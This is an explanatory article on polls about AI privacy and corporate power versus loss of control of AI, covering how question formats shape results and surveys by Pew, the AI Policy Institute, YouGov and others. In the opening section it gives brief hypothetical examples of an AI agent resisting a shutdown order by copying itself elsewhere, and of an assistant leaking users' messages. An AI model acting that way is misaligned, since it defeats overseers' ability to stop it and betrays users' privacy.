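# Public opinion polls on AI privacy and corporate power versus loss of control

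## The two worries and how polls measure them

Polling organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom have regularly asked people about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2020s. Two camps in the debate over AI cite the results. One is mainly worried about surveillance and the power of technology companies, and the other about AI escaping human control. Both say the public is on their side, and both can cite polls with large majorities, because many people hold both worries and because which worry ranks higher depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

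### The worries

The privacy worry is that AI leads to surveillance or to the collection, exposure or misuse of personal data. For example, an AI assistant with access to someone's messages and files might pass their contents to the company running it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, calls AI agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*).

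Corporate power is the influence that a few technology companies gain over the economy, politics and daily life through AI. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives the example of surveillance pricing, in which companies gather large amounts of data on each customer and use it to set an individual price for groceries, a taxi ride or a flat. This example also involves personal data, and campaigners often treat privacy and corporate power as one cause. But someone may object to a handful of firms owning most of the world's AI even if those firms never leaked a record.

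Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. For example, an AI agent that runs a company's computers might receive an order to shut down, copy itself to another machine and keep running. Pollsters often ask about human extinction instead, which is a different question because people could lose control of an AI system without anyone dying, and terrorists could kill a great many people with an AI system that obeyed them.

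### Why the comparison is disputed

Whittaker has made the case for the first camp for years. She calls AI a surveillance technology (Maruccia, *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss*). In Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024), she argued that because models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, companies will try to recover the money by selling personal information. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity, she told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. She was still disputing forecasts of an "AI apocalypse" in October 2026 (Mohan, 2026, *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*). The European think tank FEPS (2026) makes a political version of the argument, that an "AI dictatorship" requires only an alliance of very rich companies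 with very powerful states, not superintelligence.

The other camp wants governments to deal with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, before anyone builds it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, has gathered signatures from Hinton and many others for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it.

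Both camps appeal to public opinion, and both overstate their support. In the World Economic Forum's *Privacy is ‘the most valuable right of all’, says Signal’s president* (2025), Whittaker says that people are "waking up" to privacy. *Artificial Power* describes public opinion as "moving decisively against the entrenched power of tech firms". Yet a companion chapter, AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, concedes that the industry's incentive to hurt working people "appears not to be widely understood yet". On loss of control, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark,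 summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). His 95% includes nearly a third of the sample who chose neither the delay or ban nor the fastest possible development.

### Control and misuse

The word "control" is also ambiguous in discussions of AI. It can mean a person's say over the use of AI in their own life, society's regulation of AI through laws and public bodies, or human control over AI systems themselves. "Loss of control" refers only to the third meaning, where AI escapes human control altogether.

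Different senses of "control" come up within a few minutes of each other in an interview that Eileen Yam, director of science and society research at Pew Research Center, gave to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Yam mentions that 61% of American adults want more control over how AI is used in their lives. She then illustrates the worry about control by quoting a respondent who wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI", and later describes answers that mentioned the film *Terminator*. A person could be in the 61% because they want to switch off the AI summaries on their phone. A headline that "most Americans want more control of AI" would therefore be accurate about personal control but would give no evidence about fear of rogue machines.

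Misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI as a tool, should also be kept separate. When a fraudster clones a voice to rob someone's parents, the system does what its user wants, so nobody has lost control of it. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio draws the same distinction in the statement that Hardin published, where he asks for systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use" (misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend). Misuse also differs from corporate power, since the fraudster has none, and a company can use AI to dominate a market without breaking the law or wishing anyone harm. Some cases overlap. A government that tracks dissidents with AI is misusing it and also giving people reason to worry about privacy. When a pollster offers "AI in the wrong hands" as an answer, we cannot tell whose hands the respondent had in mind.

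### Four ways to ask

In a rating question, people say how worried they are about each item separately, so every item can score high. The answers show how widespread a worry is, but they are weak evidence about priorities. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found 46% of adult US citizens at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov had asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. Two months later, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) said that "the vast majority" of Americans saw an existential threat in recent polling. This may have referred to a different poll, but YouGov's 46% was not a majority.

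A pick list has people choose a limited number of worries from a list. Since choosing one means leaving out another, the results give some indication of priorities. They also depend on which other worries are listed and how finely the pollster divides them. If "data collection" and "facial recognition" are separate entries, people worried about privacy may split between them, while people worried about loss of control may have only one entry to choose. A worry that 12% pick may still trouble most of the other 88%.

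A forced-choice question makes people choose between two or more stated options. It shows which option the most people choose, but not how much they care about it or whether they would have ranked something unlisted higher. The wording of the options also matters a great deal, as an example in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* illustrates. In January 2002, 52% of one half of a sample said that President Bush should focus on domestic policy and 34% said foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. An AI poll that made people choose between "machines escaping human control" and "market concentration" would have much the same problem.

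An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. It is the best test of what is already on people's minds, but it produces lower percentages for nearly everything. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of Americans chose the economy from a list of five issues as the one that mattered most to their vote, but only 35% named it when they weren't given a list. Without the list, 43% of respondents gave an answer that wasn't one of the five, compared with 8% of those who saw it. So a low share from an open-ended question, such as the 17% who named loss of control among Americans who told Pew that AI's risks were high, isn't directly comparable to a 60% or 70% from a rating question, because the two measure different things.

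### A worked example

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people to rate their worries about AI, and 80 say they are worried about privacy and 70 about loss of control. In this invented example, 60 people are worried about both, 20 only about privacy, 10 only about loss of control, and 10 about neither.

Suppose the same pollster then asks the same people to pick their two biggest worries from a list of ten that also includes jobs, scams and false information. A hundred people would make 200 picks, an average of 20 per entry. Privacy might get 30 and loss of control 12, both less than half their earlier figures, even though no one's views have changed.

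Finally, the pollster makes everyone choose which of the two worries them more. Suppose most of the people who worry about both are slightly more bothered by privacy.

| Group | People | Choose privacy | Choose loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about both | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Worried about privacy only | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Worried about loss of control only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Worried about neither | 10 | 5 | 5 |
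| Total | 100 | 75 | 25 |

The gap is 10 points in the ratings but 50 in the forced choice. The increase comes almost entirely from the 60 people with both worries, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one in a forced choice. The ratings also don't determine which way those 60 people lean. If 50 of them had leaned towards loss of control, the ratings would still be 80 and 70, but loss of control would have won the forced choice by 65 to 35.

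### Who answers, and how exact the numbers are

Most of these surveys take place online, using one of two kinds of panel. Pollsters recruit a probability panel by random sampling, for example from postal addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often for rewards, and pollsters weight their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three probability-based panels with three opt-in samples, almost 30,000 American adults in all. Everyone answered the same questionnaire in 2021, and Pew checked the results against 28 benchmarks from official sources, such as voter turnout. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew attributes much of the difference to "bogus respondents", who make little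 effort to answer truthfully and mostly click yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability-based panels. Bogus respondents would presumably also say they were worried about whatever a pollster named.

Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They disclose that they work for a survey firm that sells both probability and nonprobability samples. Pew's benchmarks were also mostly facts about people's lives, so nobody knows how large the error is for opinions about AI. As a rough guide, panel error could easily explain a 5-point gap between two worries but is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

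The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only the error from random sampling, not errors from bogus respondents or badly worded questions. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When the share is near 50%, that is about 3 points either way with 1,000 people and about 1.4 with 5,000. The margin doubles for the gap between the two sides of a forced choice, so 53% to 47% in a poll of 1,000 is close to a tie. Opt-in panels are not drawn at random, so for them the formula is an approximation that depends on the weighting having worked.

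### Agreement bias and double-barrelled questions

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with any statement offered. Pew Research Center notes that it is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and recommends asking people to choose between opposing statements instead of whether they agree with a single one. The bias ought to be a serious concern in polls about AI, since many people have no settled view on the subject. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked 2,050 Americans whether they agreed that AI's primary purpose is to assist and empower consumers, and whether they agreed that AI should be regulated to protect consumers. Someone who agreed out of habit would have increased both the measured optimism about AI and the measured support for regulation.

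A double-barrelled question combines two claims but allows only one answer. "Are you worried that AI companies collect too much data and have too much power?" is an example because a yes could come from either worry. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "safe and controllable" has this problem to a small degree. A parent worried about chatbots giving children bad advice and a researcher worried about AI escaping human control could both choose that answer, and the 64% includes both.

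Wording does not always change poll results. YouGov's April 2023 poll on AI and human extinction followed an earlier version that critics said had primed people by asking about machines overtaking human intelligence. For the second version, YouGov changed the question order, added the other causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. In both versions, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, with and without arguments from each side, and support stayed between 57% and 61%.

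### Do the worries compete?

Critics of the loss-of-control camp often claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. *Nature*'s editors made the argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar*, a later paper on risk assessment, examines at length.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested whether reading about existential threats from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an opt-in platform: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI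 as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be consistent across groups. Across the three studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

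The existential headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it by 0.18 points. The only evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the second study, where their readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, though they rated the impact of the two about equally.

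This is decent evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least just after they have read a few headlines. It applies only partly to the two worries here, because the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and job loss, and they name neither privacy nor corporate power among them. Their conclusion also rests on rating questions, which are poorly suited to detecting a trade-off because every item can score high. If the harms compete for a legislature's limited time, people's ratings of each harm would not reveal that competition.

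In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a response on the forum LessWrong, extends the point to most worries about AI. That seems right about what people feel, but policies addressing those worries can conflict. Moxie Marlinspike, who runs Confer, a chatbot service whose conversations only the user can read, says that AI safety work is building "a machinery of mass surveillance" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). A company that checks conversations for dangerous requests has to be able to read them, so someone who told a pollster they were very worried about both privacy and loss of control would have to decide which worried them more.

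## Pew surveys and polls on the power of technology companies

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, has asked Americans the same question about AI every year since 2021 and has added others about privacy, companies and government. It has asked far more about privacy than about loss of control, and almost nothing about corporate power itself.

### How Pew finds its respondents

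Pew runs these surveys on its American Trends Panel, a probability panel. Since 2018, it has recruited members by mailing letters to a random sample of households from the Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew includes an advance payment with each letter and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. Most members answer online and a few by telephone.

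Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 88% of the panel members Pew approached for its June 2025 survey took part. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who turned down the original invitation or later left the panel, was 3%. Pew weights the answers by gender, race, education, party and other characteristics, but this can't correct for panelists who differ in temperament from others in their demographic group. Someone who hates giving personal information to strangers is presumably less likely to join a survey panel, so Pew may slightly understate worry about privacy.

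### 2021 to 2023

In November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited. Pew also asked them to explain their answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* lists job loss as one of the top reasons for concern. People also mentioned surveillance and AI becoming too powerful.

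The share who were more concerned than excited was still only 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after that release. By August 2023 it had risen to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. This often-cited series measures a general mood, so someone who fears for their job and someone who fears rogue machines would give the same answer.

The August 2023 survey, of 11,201 adults, did ask about privacy directly. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 53% said AI was doing more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, 10% said it helped more, and 37% weren't sure. Privacy stood out among the eight areas in the survey. On finding products online, for example, 49% said AI mostly helped and 15% said it mostly hurt. More educated people were generally more positive about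 AI, but they were more negative about its effect on privacy, with 59% of college graduates saying it did more harm than good, compared with half of other adults. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't fully explain the worry about privacy.

### August 2024: seven worries, none about loss of control

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that the privacy camp can cite most easily. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 adults how concerned they were about each of seven things. It also asked 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The table gives the share who were extremely or very concerned. Some figures could be off by a point because they are sums of two rounded numbers.

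| Concern | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% |
| People's personal information being misused by AI | 70% | 59% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| AI leading to less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| AI leading to job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

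Data misuse came second, behind impersonation, which is a form of misuse. But respondents rated each item separately, and every item got a majority of the public. The wording also doesn't specify whether a technology company, a criminal or a government agency misuses the data.

None of the seven items is about loss of control, so the 70% can't show that Americans worry more about their data than about AI escaping human control. None is about corporate power either. Pew's closest questions to loss of control were in a separate set about the next 20 years. In that set, 40% of the public and 25% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would think on its own, and 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought the same about AI causing major harm to humans. But an AI system could think on its own and still follow instructions, and major harm could come from fraudsters or bad medical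 advice without any loss of control.

Pew also asked how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in companies and 62% had little or none in the government. The experts were almost as doubtful, at 55% and 53%. Of the experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of the experts who worked at companies.

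Despite their doubts about the government, 58% of the public were more worried that it would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

### June 2025: reasons in people's own words

Concern about loss of control was more prominent in Pew's next survey, which used an open-ended question. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. In a randomly chosen half of the sample, Pew asked everyone who gave such a rating (1,515 people) for their main reason. One answer could count in several categories.

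Pew Research Center (2025) published the full list of categories. Pew asked this question only of the 57% of adults who rated the risks high, so the last column of the table below is each share multiplied by 57%, an estimate of the share of all adults. For control, the estimate is 0.17 × 0.57 = 0.097, or about 10%.

| Main reason for rating the risks high | Of those who rated them high | Of all adults |
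|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Makes information less accurate | 18% | 10% |
| Human control of AI | 17% | 10% |
| – AI taking over | 9% | 5% |
| – No control over AI | 8% | 5% |
| People using AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | 5% |
| – Distrust of technology companies in general | 2% | 1% |
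| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | 3% |
| – Privacy or security | 3% | 2% |

In the August 2024 ratings, 70% of adults were highly concerned about the misuse of personal information. Ten months later, only about 2% rated AI's risks high and volunteered privacy or security as the main reason. Concern is very unlikely to have collapsed in that time. Most people will say they are very concerned about their data if a pollster mentions it, but few bring it up themselves as the main reason AI is dangerous.

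The estimates for all adults probably understate how many people hold each worry. Pew didn't ask people who rated the risks as medium to explain why, and some of them might also have named control or privacy. Also, 16% of the people it did ask didn't answer.

The 17% also isn't a clean measure of loss of control. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* illustrates the category with the answer about slow regulation that Eileen Yam quoted to 80,000 Hours. Yam said that its writer was talking about control "at a policy level, at a regulatory level". Later in the interview the host, Rob Wiblin, described the 17% as people concerned about "loss of control of AI", which is how people tend to cite the figure.

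But some of the answers clearly were about machines. Yam said that "a notable share" of the open-ended responses mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. She thinks films prepared people to fear AI decades before chatbots existed, and that this never happened with other technology. She couldn't recall a feature film about a sinister smartphone. The fear is real and people bring it up unprompted, but it may come more from films than from anything they know about current AI systems.

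Even if only "AI taking over" counts as loss of control, more respondents named it than named privacy and security (9% to 3%). With 1,515 respondents, sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap, but the order of the questions might explain some of it. According to the questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025), before respondents explained their ratings they had answered questions about telling AI-made pictures and text from human ones, how much control they had over AI in their lives, and whether AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. The three most common reasons they then gave were eroded abilities, inaccurate information and control. None of the earlier AI questions mentioned privacy. How much difference this made is unknown, but the answers were less spontaneous than they look. Pew also asked about risks "for society", which may have led some people to leave out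 problems they consider personal, such as a leaked medical record.

In one of those earlier questions, 61% said they want more personal control, up from 55% in 2024. Only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. The 61% figure probably supports the privacy camp, if it supports either. It is also six times the share of adults who gave control as their reason for rating AI's risks high.

### The 2026 reports

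Pew published two more sets of results in 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. It found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, but familiarity had not reassured them about their data. 71% said increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said it would make it more secure. The 71% is not a rise from the 53% recorded in 2023, because the earlier question was about what AI was already doing and the new one was about what it would do. Both results were very lopsided, and the 2026 split is among the most one-sided in polling on AI.

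In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The 63% probably includes many people who are worried about jobs or schools rather than superintelligence, so campaigners against superintelligence can't count all of it as support.

The share of respondents with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose to 67%. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but a partisan gap opened between those years. Democrats and Republicans distrusted the companies about equally in 2024, at 59% and 60%. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans did.

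Pew's August 2026 report, based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Concern among adults under 30 reached 55%, up from 31% in 2021 and the first majority in that age group. Across all ages, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% in 2024. Neither question is directly about privacy, corporate power or loss of control. The list of questions from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that Pew was holding other questions for later release.

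### Two polls that come closer to corporate power

Two American polls from mid-2026 come closer to measuring concern about how powerful companies are, rather than confidence that they will act responsibly.

Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters between June 12 and 15 whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the future of the country. Its pollsters drew the sample at random from a national voter file and reached people by telephone or text message. Fifty-two percent chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government, a gap within its margin of error of about 6 points. The change since 2019 is more convincing. That year, 58% chose the government and 35% chose technology companies.

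Some of that shift may come from fewer people declining to choose, since the two answers add up to 93% in 2019 and 99% in 2026. That could account for only a few points of the 17-point rise for Big Tech. Chris Anderson, the Democrat on the bipartisan team that runs the poll, attributes the change to voters asking whether rapid growth has "concentrated too much power" in institutions outside public accountability. He may be right, but the question was about Big Tech, which also covers social media and online shopping, and it didn't ask voters for their reasons.

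The question was also a forced choice with no AI system among the options, so it shows that Big Tech has overtaken big government as a perceived threat, but not how Big Tech compares with loss of control. When Fox asked voters to describe their feelings about AI, only 2% raised privacy and 1% mentioned science-fiction fears. Fox also asked about personal control, and 79% said that they controlled technology, while 20% said technology controlled them, about the same as nearly 30 years earlier.

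The other poll, by CBS News and YouGov, surveyed 2,064 adults from YouGov's opt-in panel between May 13 and 15. It asked whether AI companies and developers were "trying to encourage AI's use" for each of four purposes, with only yes or no as an answer. These are the shares who said yes, from the full results that CBS News (2026) released:

| Purpose | Yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
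| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

The 78% for power is the strongest support in any of these polls for the view of people who worry about corporate power, and it crosses party lines, with 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans saying yes. But all four purposes scored between 68% and 78%, which is what we'd expect if agreement bias, or bogus respondents clicking yes, had pushed all of them up. Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have said that the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. Many of them may see the pursuit of power as ordinary business behaviour. Respondents weren't asked whether the companies' aims worried them.

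### What distrust of AI companies shows

Campaigners against surveillance and campaigners against superintelligence can both cite the 59% who lack confidence in AI companies. The first group would read it as fear of what the companies will do with their power, and the second as doubt that the companies can keep AI safe. The question supports both readings because "responsibly" is so broad. Someone who thinks a chatbot company will sell her medical questions to an insurer would tell Pew she had "not too much" confidence. So would someone who thinks the company will release a system it can't switch off because a competitor is about to do the same, and someone who has simply had a lot of wrong answers from chatbots.

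The experts Pew interviewed had the same mix of complaints. One, who worked for a private company, doubted that companies gave responsibility enough weight when deciding what to pursue and how fast to release it, which is a complaint about safety, or at least about haste. Another objected to airport face scans and wanted to know where the data went.

Some of the distrust probably has little to do with AI. More people doubt the government than doubt the companies, so part of the 59% may reflect low confidence in large institutions generally. Party politics also matters. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, Republicans gained confidence in the companies and in the government's ability to regulate AI, while Democrats lost confidence in both. The two parties probably would not have moved in opposite directions if distrust of the companies were mainly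 a judgement about surveillance or runaway AI.

This distrust, together with the 58% who fear too little regulation, is decent evidence that most Americans don't want to leave AI to the companies that build it. But both camps share that view. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask the 59% who distrust the companies what they expect the companies to do wrong, and Pew hasn't published such a follow-up. The closest is the open-ended question from June 2025, in which 2% of those who rated AI's risks high gave distrust of technology companies as a main reason.

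## American polls on losing control of AI

Pew has asked Americans few questions about AI escaping human control. The highest figures on the subject come from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls voters and argues for government safety rules on the most advanced AI systems.

In 2023 YouGov polled American voters for the institute and found that 76% thought AI could threaten human existence and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The 76% includes anyone who thought such a threat was possible, however unlikely. Critics of corporate power could equally cite the 82%.

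### The off-switch survey

In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels and asked whether they agreed with three statements about control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the results:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% |
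| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |

All three are single statements with no counterargument, the format most open to agreement bias. The one about Congress is also double-barrelled, so a voter who thinks the risk is remote but wants Congress to monitor it cannot answer accurately.

The off-switch statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawbacks. According to the institute's own report, academic researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem, so a law requiring guaranteed shutdown might amount to a ban on the most powerful systems. Voters don't seem to want such a ban. In another question, only 21% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's over mandatory safety rules.

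The full questionnaire in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives some idea of how much counterarguments affect support. For eight other proposals, from export controls to whistleblower protection, the institute gave both supporters' and critics' arguments, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. The gap isn't a clean measure because the policies differ, and mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

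Question order may also have contributed to this result. If the institute published its questions in the order it asked them, voters had already read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before they reached the statements about control.

### The institute's defence

The institute says it measured policy preferences mainly through forced choices, "with each option paired against its strongest objection". Voters still preferred mandatory safety rules to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%.

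The wording only partly supports this defence. The question behind the 78% describes two approaches but gives no argument against safety rules, such as expense or delay. Three other forced-choice questions did include such an argument. In one, the institute told voters that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation, and they still preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. This is good evidence that voters support oversight even after hearing an objection to it.

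These questions are weaker evidence about loss of control because most of the dangers they mention are forms of misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The option that 78% chose was meant to stop AI both from helping people make bioweapons and from evading human control, so a voter could have chosen it for either reason.

The institute also cites a 2023 check on its panel, in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording. The results closely matched, but any bias in the wording would have affected both surveys. Both panels are opt-in, so they could also share the same errors, and the check is three years older than the survey.

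The institute's June 2026 result for young voters looks odd. It found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Pew's probability panel, asked a similar question in the same month, put concern among adults under 30 at 55%. The gap may come from the different age bands and from sampling error, which could be 5 to 7 points for a single age group. It may also mean that the institute's panel is less reliable for young people.

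A bigger problem for the dispute between the two camps is that none of the institute's 25 questions about AI mentions privacy, surveillance or the power of technology companies. The closest is a choice between safety standards led by the government, which 62% preferred, and standards led by companies, which 24% preferred. The critics the institute quoted on power were worried about the government's influence over companies. So we can't tell from the survey whether the 84% would have been just as keen for Congress to deal with data collection.

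### An outside check

In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel about what the government's priorities on AI should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

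Some priorities in this rating question scored much lower. Only about half of respondents gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so they were evidently not approving everything interviewers asked about. The result makes it much harder to dismiss the institute's figures as a product of its panel or its agree/disagree format.

However, worker protection did just as well as control in the poll. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, also lists minimising environmental harm among the poll's priorities, but mentions no item on privacy or corporate power. The phrase "under human control" is also broad. Someone who wants a doctor to check an AI system's diagnosis would presumably call human control very important, even without any view on rogue machines.

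A September CBS News poll found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans favoured prioritising human control, but 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans and 64% of respondents overall.

### Extinction questions

Polls about human extinction give much more varied results. The best known is YouGov's 2023 question, which found 46% at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In March 2026 YouGov asked about technology in general. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that a technology would end humanity. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially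 threaten human survival".

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI could threaten human existence | 76% |
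| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |

The wording explains much of this spread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but could not reasonably call extinction likely. A campaigner who cites the 73% and a sceptic who cites the 27% may be describing the same public. The difference between YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% also does not show that fear has surged since 2023.

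*The Argument* also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and named it, so most of the 6% probably had another concern about AI in mind, perhaps jobs.

Jain's title goes too far in saying that the 25% "don't care". With only two choices, a voter struggling to pay the rent may well leave out a danger she takes seriously. It is fair to conclude that fear of extinction wasn't deciding many votes last summer.

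The fear has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

### Both worries in the same survey

YouGov's March 2026 survey offers a rough comparison between fear of extinction and worry about privacy. It found that 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, 83% about the effects of technology on personal privacy, and 76% about its effects on government surveillance. But YouGov asked about all technology, including phones and social media, so the 83% isn't a measure of worry about AI. Extinction is also a much more extreme outcome than loss of control.

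Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, commissioned YouGov to run a larger survey specifically about AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results as the first Anthropic Public Record. Respondents saw 20 possible harms from AI, flagged each one that personally concerned them, and then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or higher as worried.

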